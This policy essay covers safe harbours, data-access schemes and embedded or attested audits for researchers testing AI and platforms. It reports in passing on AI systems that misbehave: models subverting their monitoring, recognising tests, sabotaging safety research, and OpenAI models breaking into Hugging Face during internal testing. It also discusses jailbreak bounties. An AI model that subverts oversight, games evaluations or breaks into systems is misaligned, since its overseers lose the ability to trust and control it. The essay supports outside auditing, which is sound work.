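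The policy covers tests that the copyright exemption leaves out, because it does not require the researcher to own the machine or have the operator's permission. It has less legal force than the exemption, since the department can withdraw it without consulting anyone and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. It also concerns security, so it does not clearly cover research into bias. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported after the 2024 ruling that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose flaws in AI systems.

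### Statutory defences in Europe and Britain

A defence in legislation is harder to withdraw than an instruction to prosecutors. Since February 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission. They must act without intent to harm and do no more than is needed to prove the flaw. Since 2024, they must also send a first notice to the organisation and the national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. They need the authority's agreement before publishing.

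Portugal added a defence for researchers to its cybercrime law in December 2025. To qualify, they must report a flaw immediately and may not seek financial gain beyond their normal professional pay. Within ten days of the flaw being fixed, they must delete any data they obtained. The defence does not cover methods such as phishing or attacks that overload a service.

Both laws are clearer than the American arrangements about what a researcher has to do, but they restrict publication or method. Under a rule like Belgium's, Felten's team would have needed official consent to publish its results. A researcher in either country who tests a server in California may still face an American lawsuit.

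Germany and Britain have been slower to adopt a defence. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in November 2024, as the governing coalition collapsed, and parliament did not pass it before the election. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorised access a crime, with no public-interest defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards.

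The Belgian and Portuguese laws also concern security vulnerabilities. A model that treats applicants differently by race may have no such vulnerability, so someone testing for bias probably needs another legal basis in both countries.

### Why a closed account stays closed

These measures limit what a court or prosecutor can do to a researcher, but none requires a company to give the researcher access. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) shows that existing exemptions allow Americans to jailbreak their own phones. A bank's server can still reject a phone that fails attestation, leaving an owner who has broken no copyright law unable to make a payment.

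The provider of a hosted AI model has almost complete control over who can use it. Suppose a company closes a researcher's account because the researcher sent hundreds of jailbreak prompts. The Copyright Office does not regard the prompts as circumvention, and a federal prosecutor might accept that they were good-faith security research, but the account would remain closed. The researcher may also be unable to open another if the company limits how many accounts a person can verify, as OpenAI does.

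Legal permission therefore helps people most when they already have what they want to study, such as a phone, a voting machine or a downloaded model. Klyman and colleagues warned in 2024 that a DMCA exemption would not be enough for AI researchers, who in effect risked bans under companies' terms of service. Several companies had told the group they would not change their practices until the government required it, though some now promise to protect approved researchers.

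A law could go further and place a duty on the provider. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to require AI companies to share data with researchers and to protect research on their platforms. They proposed protecting research through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill whose safe harbour covers research on social media and probably excludes hosted AI models. Even a wider safe harbour would leave the researcher in the example without an account, unless the law also required the company to explain bans, hear appeals and restore access when the research met the agreed conditions.

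## Admitting vetted researchers: special devices, access programmes and safe harbours

A company can refuse a researcher an account even when the law protects that researcher from being sued. Some companies and governments therefore give researchers special access, so someone has to decide who counts as a researcher. Apple decides who can borrow its specially built iPhones. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides, and the platform must hand over data. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith research from lawsuits or account bans. It can work without anyone choosing researchers in advance, because their conduct can be judged after the research is done.

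### Apple's research iPhone

An ordinary iPhone runs only software that Apple has approved. Researchers who want to examine its inner layers must find and exploit a flaw, and they lose access once Apple learns of the flaw and fixes it. This gives them a reason to keep flaws secret.

Apple's Security Research Device removes that reason. Apple has offered it since 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Seeks Researchers for 2026 iPhone Security Program*. Researchers can open a command line, run any tool, set a program's permissions, and change the kernel, the core of the operating system. Apple lets them study every part of the phone except Apple Pay and other companies' apps.

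Apple lends the phone for 12 months and can renew the loan. The phone must stay on the participant's premises, and only people Apple has authorised may use it. Applicants must be adults in an eligible country who have not worked for Apple in the past 12 months. They also need a record of finding security flaws, though not necessarily in Apple's products. In an earlier round, Apple (2023) also offered phones to some university teachers, which gave a few students access before they had a record of their own. Supply is limited, and this year's applications closed on 30 October.

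Apple said in 2023 that participants had found 130 high-impact vulnerabilities. The figure does not show how many of these they found only because of the programme, because Apple mainly picks people who have found flaws before, and some of them would probably have found flaws without the phone.

The main dispute has been over when researchers can publish the flaws they find. MacRumors' *Apple Launches Security Research Device Program* (2020) quotes the original terms, which barred participants from discussing a flaw with others until a publication date set by Apple. Ben Hawkes, who then led Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, said the restriction would keep his team out. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, even if the maker has not fixed the flaw, to put pressure on slow companies. Apple promised to fix flaws as soon as practical but set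 no deadline.

Apple's current guidelines still require participants to promptly report any flaw they find, or even confirm, with the phone. The guidelines give no publication date, so applicants would need to check the full agreement for one. Researchers who don't use the phone at all in their work don't have to report what they find. They may still be able to rely on the *Terms and Conditions* of Apple's bug bounty, which waive its ban on reverse engineering for good-faith research that they intend to report.

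Lending researchers separate phones is safer than unlocking ordinary ones, because an impostor who got hold of a research phone could use it to look for flaws but not to switch off the protections on a customer's phone. However, it excludes tinkerers, who usually want to change the phone they carry every day.

### Article 40: a regulator decides

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. They must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children. Under Article 40, they must also give researchers data to study those risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

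Researchers can get platform data by two routes. They apply directly to the platform for data that is already visible on its site, such as public posts. For internal data, they first need a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers", which has been possible since October 2025. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles the most platforms. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) says the regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered.

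Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* and the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, describe the Irish procedure for accessing internal data.

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in their own country or directly to the Irish one.
2. If they applied at home, that regulator gives a preliminary opinion and forwards the application.
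3. The Irish regulator checks seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and ask for no more than the project needs. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
4. If the researcher meets the conditions, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
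5. The platform can ask for changes, which may lead to mediation, or challenge the request under Irish law.
6. Once the researcher has access, the regulator monitors them and can end it if they no longer meet the conditions.

A refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review by an independent person. The reviewer can only recommend that the regulator reconsider, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an updated text of the Irish law. Researchers whose access the regulator plans to end can ask for the same review. This is a weak appeal, but Apple's programme page does not describe any appeal.

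### The first year of vetted access

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes what happened to one of the first applications. On the day the portal opened, their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had already taken part in a pilot on how the procedure should work.

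The Irish regulator rejected the application about 80 working days later because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts. They had also said too little about their independence, their data security, why they needed the data for the period they requested, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

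Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application for data is a legal procedure, unlike the grant applications that academics know. It requires help from a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff, and a project across two universities may need a contract between them. They regret applying before the regulators had published guidance, but they do not want the process to be easy, because the data can reveal serious weaknesses in European society.

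Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine had written on 4 September, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. But AlgorithmWatch says it filed a request, which fits Weller's account better.

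More than ten months without an approval is a poor start, though some of the delay comes from regulators working with applicants over several rounds. Because no request for internal data has been approved, nobody has seen how platforms respond to one.

### How the Commission enforced access to public data

The route for public data is older, and the Commission has already enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. It later assigned three part-time employees to the task. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X sometimes left applicants waiting more than a month for an answer, but required them to reply within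 two weeks.

The Commission's decision also removed several common reasons for refusal. A platform cannot charge for this data without offering a free alternative, require researchers to belong to an institution, or reject them because they live outside the EU. Its terms also cannot forbid qualified researchers from collecting public data with their own software. The platform might still block a researcher who does this without asking first, and the researcher must then show that they qualify.

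Bruns reports figures from researchers and platforms suggesting that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. The platforms may attract different applicants, but such a large gap under the same law suggests that the company's attitude matters. The fine shows that a public authority can punish obstruction, but it came about two years after the duty began, too late for many research projects.

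### What Article 40 will mean for ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. From January 2027, researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI under Article 40. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled how far the designation extends beyond search to ordinary chat.

A vetted researcher might use Article 40 to ask how ChatGPT chooses news sources or how often users click through to them. It would not give them a model with fewer refusals, or stop OpenAI from closing their account over jailbreak prompts. Researchers may also get less from the public data route than they do on social media, because most chatbot answers are visible only to the person who asked.

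### What AI companies offered in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The companies' terms generally prohibited the methods researchers use to test safeguards, such as jailbreaks. The paper found that only three companies had an appeals process for account suspensions, and only two gave any explanation of their enforcement decisions.

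Researchers have lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. A suspended user can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company may also block their credit card and email address.

The study also drew on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. Some had chosen safer topics or shared findings only with close contacts for fear of losing access. Many had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes. The study acknowledges that this sample left out people deterred from the research altogether. The discussions are good evidence that these problems existed, but not of how common they were.

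One of the two commitments Longpre and colleagues asked companies for was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for testing and disclosure. Several companies had already made such promises for security research, but Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith. Under the proposal, companies would no longer make that decision.

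The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Either an outside organisation would approve researchers beforehand, or the company would let them appeal suspensions, with published criteria and reasons. More than 300 people signed an open letter calling for both commitments. OpenAI had already responded to a draft of the study by extending its safe harbour to model vulnerability research and academic research on model safety. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

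### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It covers tests of how a model behaves, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that adopters promise not to sue, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

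This framework addresses two complaints from 2024. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, an adopter should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw protection from research that already qualified. An adopter has to ask HackerOne to switch off the safe harbour for future research.

HackerOne's safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls, and adopting it does not change a programme's scope. A company could therefore display the badge while leaving its main model out of scope. HackerOne also does not promise that an account will stay open or that the model will answer.

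It is unclear who has adopted the framework. HackerOne's guide gives General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence as examples of organisations with safe harbours for security research, but names no adopter of the AI version. In May, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account, of which 171 had the older security safe harbour. The underlying data is unpublished. HackerOne switches the older version on by default for new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version, so fewer may have it. Researchers can look for the badge on a company's HackerOne page, then check that the model they want to test is in scope.

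### Bounties and research programmes outside cybersecurity

AI companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on many topics. Participants tested unreleased filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They needed an invitation, and newcomers had to show experience of red-teaming or finding jailbreaks. Anthropic said it limited entry so that it could give timely feedback. It closed that round within weeks and moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also used an external bounty to test Fable 5's safeguards in 2026.

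Companies pay bounties for results they have specified, such as a universal jailbreak. A researcher who wants to know why a filter blocks harmless questions about vaccines would have no such result to submit.

OpenAI selects a network of red-teamers and commissions tests from them. Some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme on safety and misuse. Other programmes give researchers free model credits, which lower the cost of research such as alignment studies but do not in themselves reduce refusals or protect the researcher's account. Applicants need to ask whether a programme offers credits, fewer refusals or account protection, and whether it is still open.

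Many biologists want to use a model for their own research rather than test it, and the cybersecurity tiers do not help them. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research.

Tinkerers cannot use any of the schemes in this section, because all of them require research. A self-taught researcher with no employer or track record cannot get Apple's phone or internal platform data, and would struggle to get into an invitation-only bounty. HackerOne's safe harbour would cover that person only at companies that have adopted it.

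### Silence, affiliation, secrecy and withdrawal

| Scheme | Who decides | Main criteria | Appeal | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's research iPhone | Apple | Track record in security research | None described | Flaws go to Apple first; the 2020 terms let Apple set the date |
| Internal platform data in the EU | National regulator | Research organisation, independence, data security, need for the data | In Ireland, a reviewer who can recommend a new decision | Researchers must publish results but protect the data |
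| Public platform data in the EU | The platform, supervised by the Commission | Independence, data security, relevance to risks in the EU | Unclear, though the Commission can fine the platform | Researchers decide, within data protection law |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Nobody in advance | Good-faith conduct | Both sides look to common standards | Researchers report flaws under each programme's rules |

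Leaving applicants without an answer can do as much harm as refusing them. Longpre and colleagues found that AI companies' access programmes often did not tell researchers that they had been rejected, so those researchers could not correct a mistake and had no decision to appeal. A deadline for replying helps only if missing it has a consequence, such as automatic referral of the application to someone outside the company.

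Access schemes often favour institutions because they are easier to check and hold responsible. The EU requires researchers to have an institutional affiliation to access internal data, and the highest cybersecurity tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic are generally for organisations. But a university affiliation is weak evidence that someone can write a careful study of public posts, and the Commission's ruling against X shows that a scheme can drop this requirement where the data is less sensitive.

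Secrecy rules differ in how much control they give the company. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy forbids researchers from revealing a flaw without notice from the company. In the policy, Anthropic also says that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Without a deadline, the company can block publication by continuing to delay it. The EU's rules for internal data instead require researchers to publish their results but bar them from sharing the data with colleagues who want to check them.

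Voluntary programmes can also end at any time. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on its platforms, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A study that compares the same measure over several years may lose its value if access stops partway through. Companies could promise to let approved projects finish, even if they close a programme to new applicants.

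### Why some access needs vetting

Responding to these failures by admitting anyone who claims to be a researcher would also let in impostors. Fraudsters have already set up accounts through Anthropic's pathways for security researchers and students.

Real researchers can also misuse access. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data about Facebook users and their friends, then passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan would have passed a check on affiliation, but one on commercial interests, like that in Article 40, would have had a better chance of stopping him.

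Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour need not help impostors, because it protects only people who followed the rules, and a court or reviewer can decide afterwards whether they did. The argument is convincing for protection from lawsuits.

The argument is weaker for technical protection. If a company leaves an account active while it investigates, the user may get dangerous instructions before anyone decides whether they acted in bad faith. A later ban cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen, though it can prevent most of the harm from someone who sends thousands of jailbreak prompts about insults or political bias. Vetting in advance is therefore easier to justify where a single answer could do serious damage than for studies of ordinary refusals, bias or inaccurate answers.

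### Universities and other third parties as vetters

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies let universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so the company could trace misuse to that organisation, which would be responsible for the researchers it approved. They cited the University of Michigan, which has been an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. For AI, they suggested starting with the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which shares computing resources with researchers, and including nonprofits such as EleutherAI.

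This would prevent a company from rejecting a researcher because their last paper embarrassed it. It would also reduce the load on the company's own reviewers, whose backlog may explain some of the lack of replies. A vetter could also know a researcher's legal name without giving it to the company, which would help the pseudonymous maintainer who fears what an AI company might have to disclose.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement fails if companies choose only a few partners or leave out critical ones. A university that could lose access for everyone if one person it approved misused the system also has a strong reason to approve its own professors and turn away strangers. The rejected TikTok application shows that this kind of vetting can demand a lot of legal and security expertise, which a small university may not have.

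A third party would therefore widen access only if some partners were required and funded to consider people without an institution. A nonprofit could review their plans, supervise their first tests and then vouch for them. The company would still need to monitor for misuse, since a university usually knows who its researchers are but not what they type into a model. For tests that could produce instructions for a weapon, a company could reasonably keep the power to refuse someone a partner has approved, as long as it gave the partner its reasons and let the partner challenge them before an outside reviewer.

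## Access for auditors: work inside the company and attested tests

An auditor with an account on which the model rarely refuses can test what it does when asked. But auditors often need to check claims about the company, for example that its training did not reward deception, or that its monitoring would catch a model trying to escape. The evidence for such claims is in the company's internal records, which no user account gives access to. Auditors can see these records by working inside the company, as four organisations agreed to do at OpenAI in November 2026. For narrower claims, the company and the auditor can seal a model and a test inside a trusted execution environment and publish an attested result that anyone can check.

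### What each finding requires

| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can users get a dangerous answer? | Answers from the released model | An ordinary account is enough |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Answers from a version without safeguards | A refusal hides the ability behind it |
| Does the model hide its abilities, or behave well because it has noticed a test? | Its written reasoning and internal activity | A good answer looks the same whatever the reason for it |
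| Did training reward the behaviour? | Training data, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | The finished model shows the result but not the cause |
| Would the company notice? | Monitoring systems, past alerts and the staff's responses | The answer depends on the company as well as the model |

Records also matter because serious misbehaviour may be rare. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring in one of every 100,000 tasks. An outside tester who runs 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once, but the company's logs of 10 million internal tasks would contain about 100 cases.

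AI companies have given outsiders some of this access for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside groups tested GPT-5's cybersecurity and biology skills with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

The same tester may get different access from different companies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examined whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so finding no sabotage by GPT-5 would be weaker evidence than finding none by the Anthropic models.

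*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing, and proposes three levels of external access.

- **AL1:** the evaluator can only send prompts and read answers, and gets minimal information.
- **AL2:** the evaluator sees part of what happens inside the model and gets substantial information.
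- **AL3:** the evaluator has full access to the model's internals and gets comprehensive information.

These levels describe tests of dangerous capabilities, so even AL3 does not necessarily include access to the company's alerts or conversations with its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) also covers the company's safety and security practices. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, and range from an audit of limited length to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A buyer of an audit would need to know both the access level and the assurance level, because an auditor who has every internal file but only a week to read them cannot give much assurance.

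The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, turns some of these ideas into commitments. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. Signatories are also expected to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

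After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against any who follow the rules. A company's disclosure procedure can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. But the code leaves "adequate" access largely undefined, so Charnock and colleagues proposed their levels.

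### Why testing the finished model is too late

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the public could use them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

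It gives two further reasons: many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and models can recognise tests and behave better during them. In a separate paper, Apollo Research argues that evaluators therefore need access to the model's internals.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the systems that align or control it or its successors.

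1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim needs different evidence. An auditor could check the second claim with a good test version of the model. Checking the third requires records of how employees used the model, and checking the fourth requires examining the monitoring.

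Apollo sells AI monitoring and would gain work from a rule requiring embedded evaluators. Its argument about the Hugging Face attack is still sound, because a test just before release cannot prevent an incident months earlier.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for the assessments, including time for the company to fix problems before publication.

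OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the assessors' own statements with the terms in that announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports |
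| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals | Lessons as the work continues; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, on released models only |

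Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

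Goodfire acts more like a consultant than an auditor. It helps OpenAI find and fix problems, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement resembles contract work. That help can make models safer, but readers should not treat it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

### How far the access falls short

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

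NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter employees from reporting problems that managers would prefer to keep quiet.

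Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on embedded evaluations, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, since earlier outside testers rarely saw training records, but the access is less than Altman promised. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

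Apollo's dispute with OpenAI became public in early December. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed Apollo had spoken out during negotiations. Talks were continuing on 5 December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

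OpenAI's announcement promised "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, without saying how many, so both sides can say they are following it. But one of the claims it lists for Apollo to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Access to part of one model's training is not enough to support that claim. METR's first assessment is also limited to a single training run, but the question it addresses is about that run, so the access could be enough. If OpenAI keeps Apollo's access as narrow as Meinke describes, it should narrow the claims to what that access can support.

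### Who controls publication

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing and made the contract's terms confidential. An assessor under such a contract could not freely explain how OpenAI had limited the work.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that in October both companies were still seeking control over what auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended redactions as protecting confidential information.

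The November agreements are an improvement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee.

Important findings could still go unpublished, because Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines to make a statement, Apollo can say so.

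The other restriction prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company could keep its most dangerous model for internal use, and the public report would not cover it. The board committee would know, but whether anyone outside OpenAI found out would depend on the committee. Governments could close this gap by requiring companies to send such findings to a regulator.

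### The UK institute's early access

Government testers can also lose access. The UK's AI Security Institute has often tested models before release, under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary. Before Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September 2026, the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share them with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes this claim to a Politico report and adds that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

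A US official told Politico that American testing came first for every new frontier model. If so, the institute faced a delay rather than a permanent ban. But the models went on sale that same day, so the institute had lost the chance to influence their release. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly wrote, and it remains unclear whether or when the institute received the models. The institute could not insist on access because either side can set the agreement aside.

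### Who can never be such an auditor

An embedded auditor needs the support of an organisation. Apollo's plan amounts to two years of one person's work, and Transluce has to pay its own staff. An independent researcher with a full-time job elsewhere could not offer the same, however skilled.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. That rules out the pseudonymous maintainer who will not reveal a legal name, and would also exclude a journalist who refuses to let the company redact a report. If a government repeated the June order against foreign nationals, most of the world's researchers would be ineligible too.

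Much of this screening is reasonable. A checkpoint without safeguards would be valuable to a thief, and an employee of a rival company should not read OpenAI's source code. The harder problem is that OpenAI chooses its own auditors. Even if all four are honest, an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

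Rules could let a regulator choose some of the auditors, or require companies to publish their selection criteria, as the EU's code does for testing after release. Neither rule would give the pseudonymous maintainer access. People like them can take part only if the company publishes evidence they can check from outside, and attestation can supply some of that evidence.

### An attested audit, step by step

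In most of the cases so far, a company used attestation to check a user's machine. In an audit, the company's machine can instead supply the evidence, and the public can verify it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this that lets the company keep its model secret from the auditor and the auditor keep the test questions secret from the company.

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test and calculate the score. Both can read its code.
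2. They start the program in a trusted execution environment. The hardware sends each of them signed evidence of which program is running.
3. The company supplies its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the questions. Each releases its decryption key only after checking the evidence.
4. The program computes a hash of the model and another of the questions. It then runs the test.
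5. The hardware signs a record that links the score to the program and both hashes. The model, the questions and the individual answers stay sealed.
6. The company publishes the record, and anyone can check the signature against the hardware manufacturer's certificate.

If the company also serves its model from attested hardware, customers can check that they are using the audited model by comparing its hash with the one in the published record. Without this check, the company could submit a cautious model for the audit and sell a different one.

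The prototype tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on standard benchmarks. The experiment shows that the procedure works, but not that a leading company would trust it with a secret model, because Llama's weights are public.

The prototype's main drawback was that it was slow. It ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which cannot use the graphics chips that normally run large models. If an ordinary processor produced five words a second, a test with 10,000 answers of 200 words each would take more than four and a half days, and a larger model would take even longer.

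Newer hardware reduces this overhead. Nvidia's H100 chip can run a model in a sealed mode, and Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* that this slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. A company with such chips could probably repeat an attested test for every release, which it would have to do because each new version has a different hash.

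The signature proves that the score is genuine, but the auditor still has to choose the right questions and enough of them. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. For a service that answers 100 million similar questions a day, that could mean up to about 300,000 failures daily.

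Keeping the questions secret stops a company from training its model to pass them, but each published score reveals a little about the test. A company that could submit hundreds of versions of its model might keep the one that happened to score best, so the auditor should limit the number of attempts and publish all the results.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses attestation in this direction for a consumer service. When an iPhone cannot handle an AI request itself, it can send the request to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple announced in 2024. Apple promises that the servers use the data only to answer the request and that nobody, including Apple's staff, can read it.

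The phone checks part of that promise. Apple lists a measurement of every production release of the server software in a public log, which it can add to but can't alter without being noticed. Before sending a user's request, the phone gets signed evidence from the servers and encrypts the request so that only servers running software from the log can read it. If Apple installed a version that saved users' requests, phones would not send data to it unless Apple had listed that version in the log, where researchers could find it.

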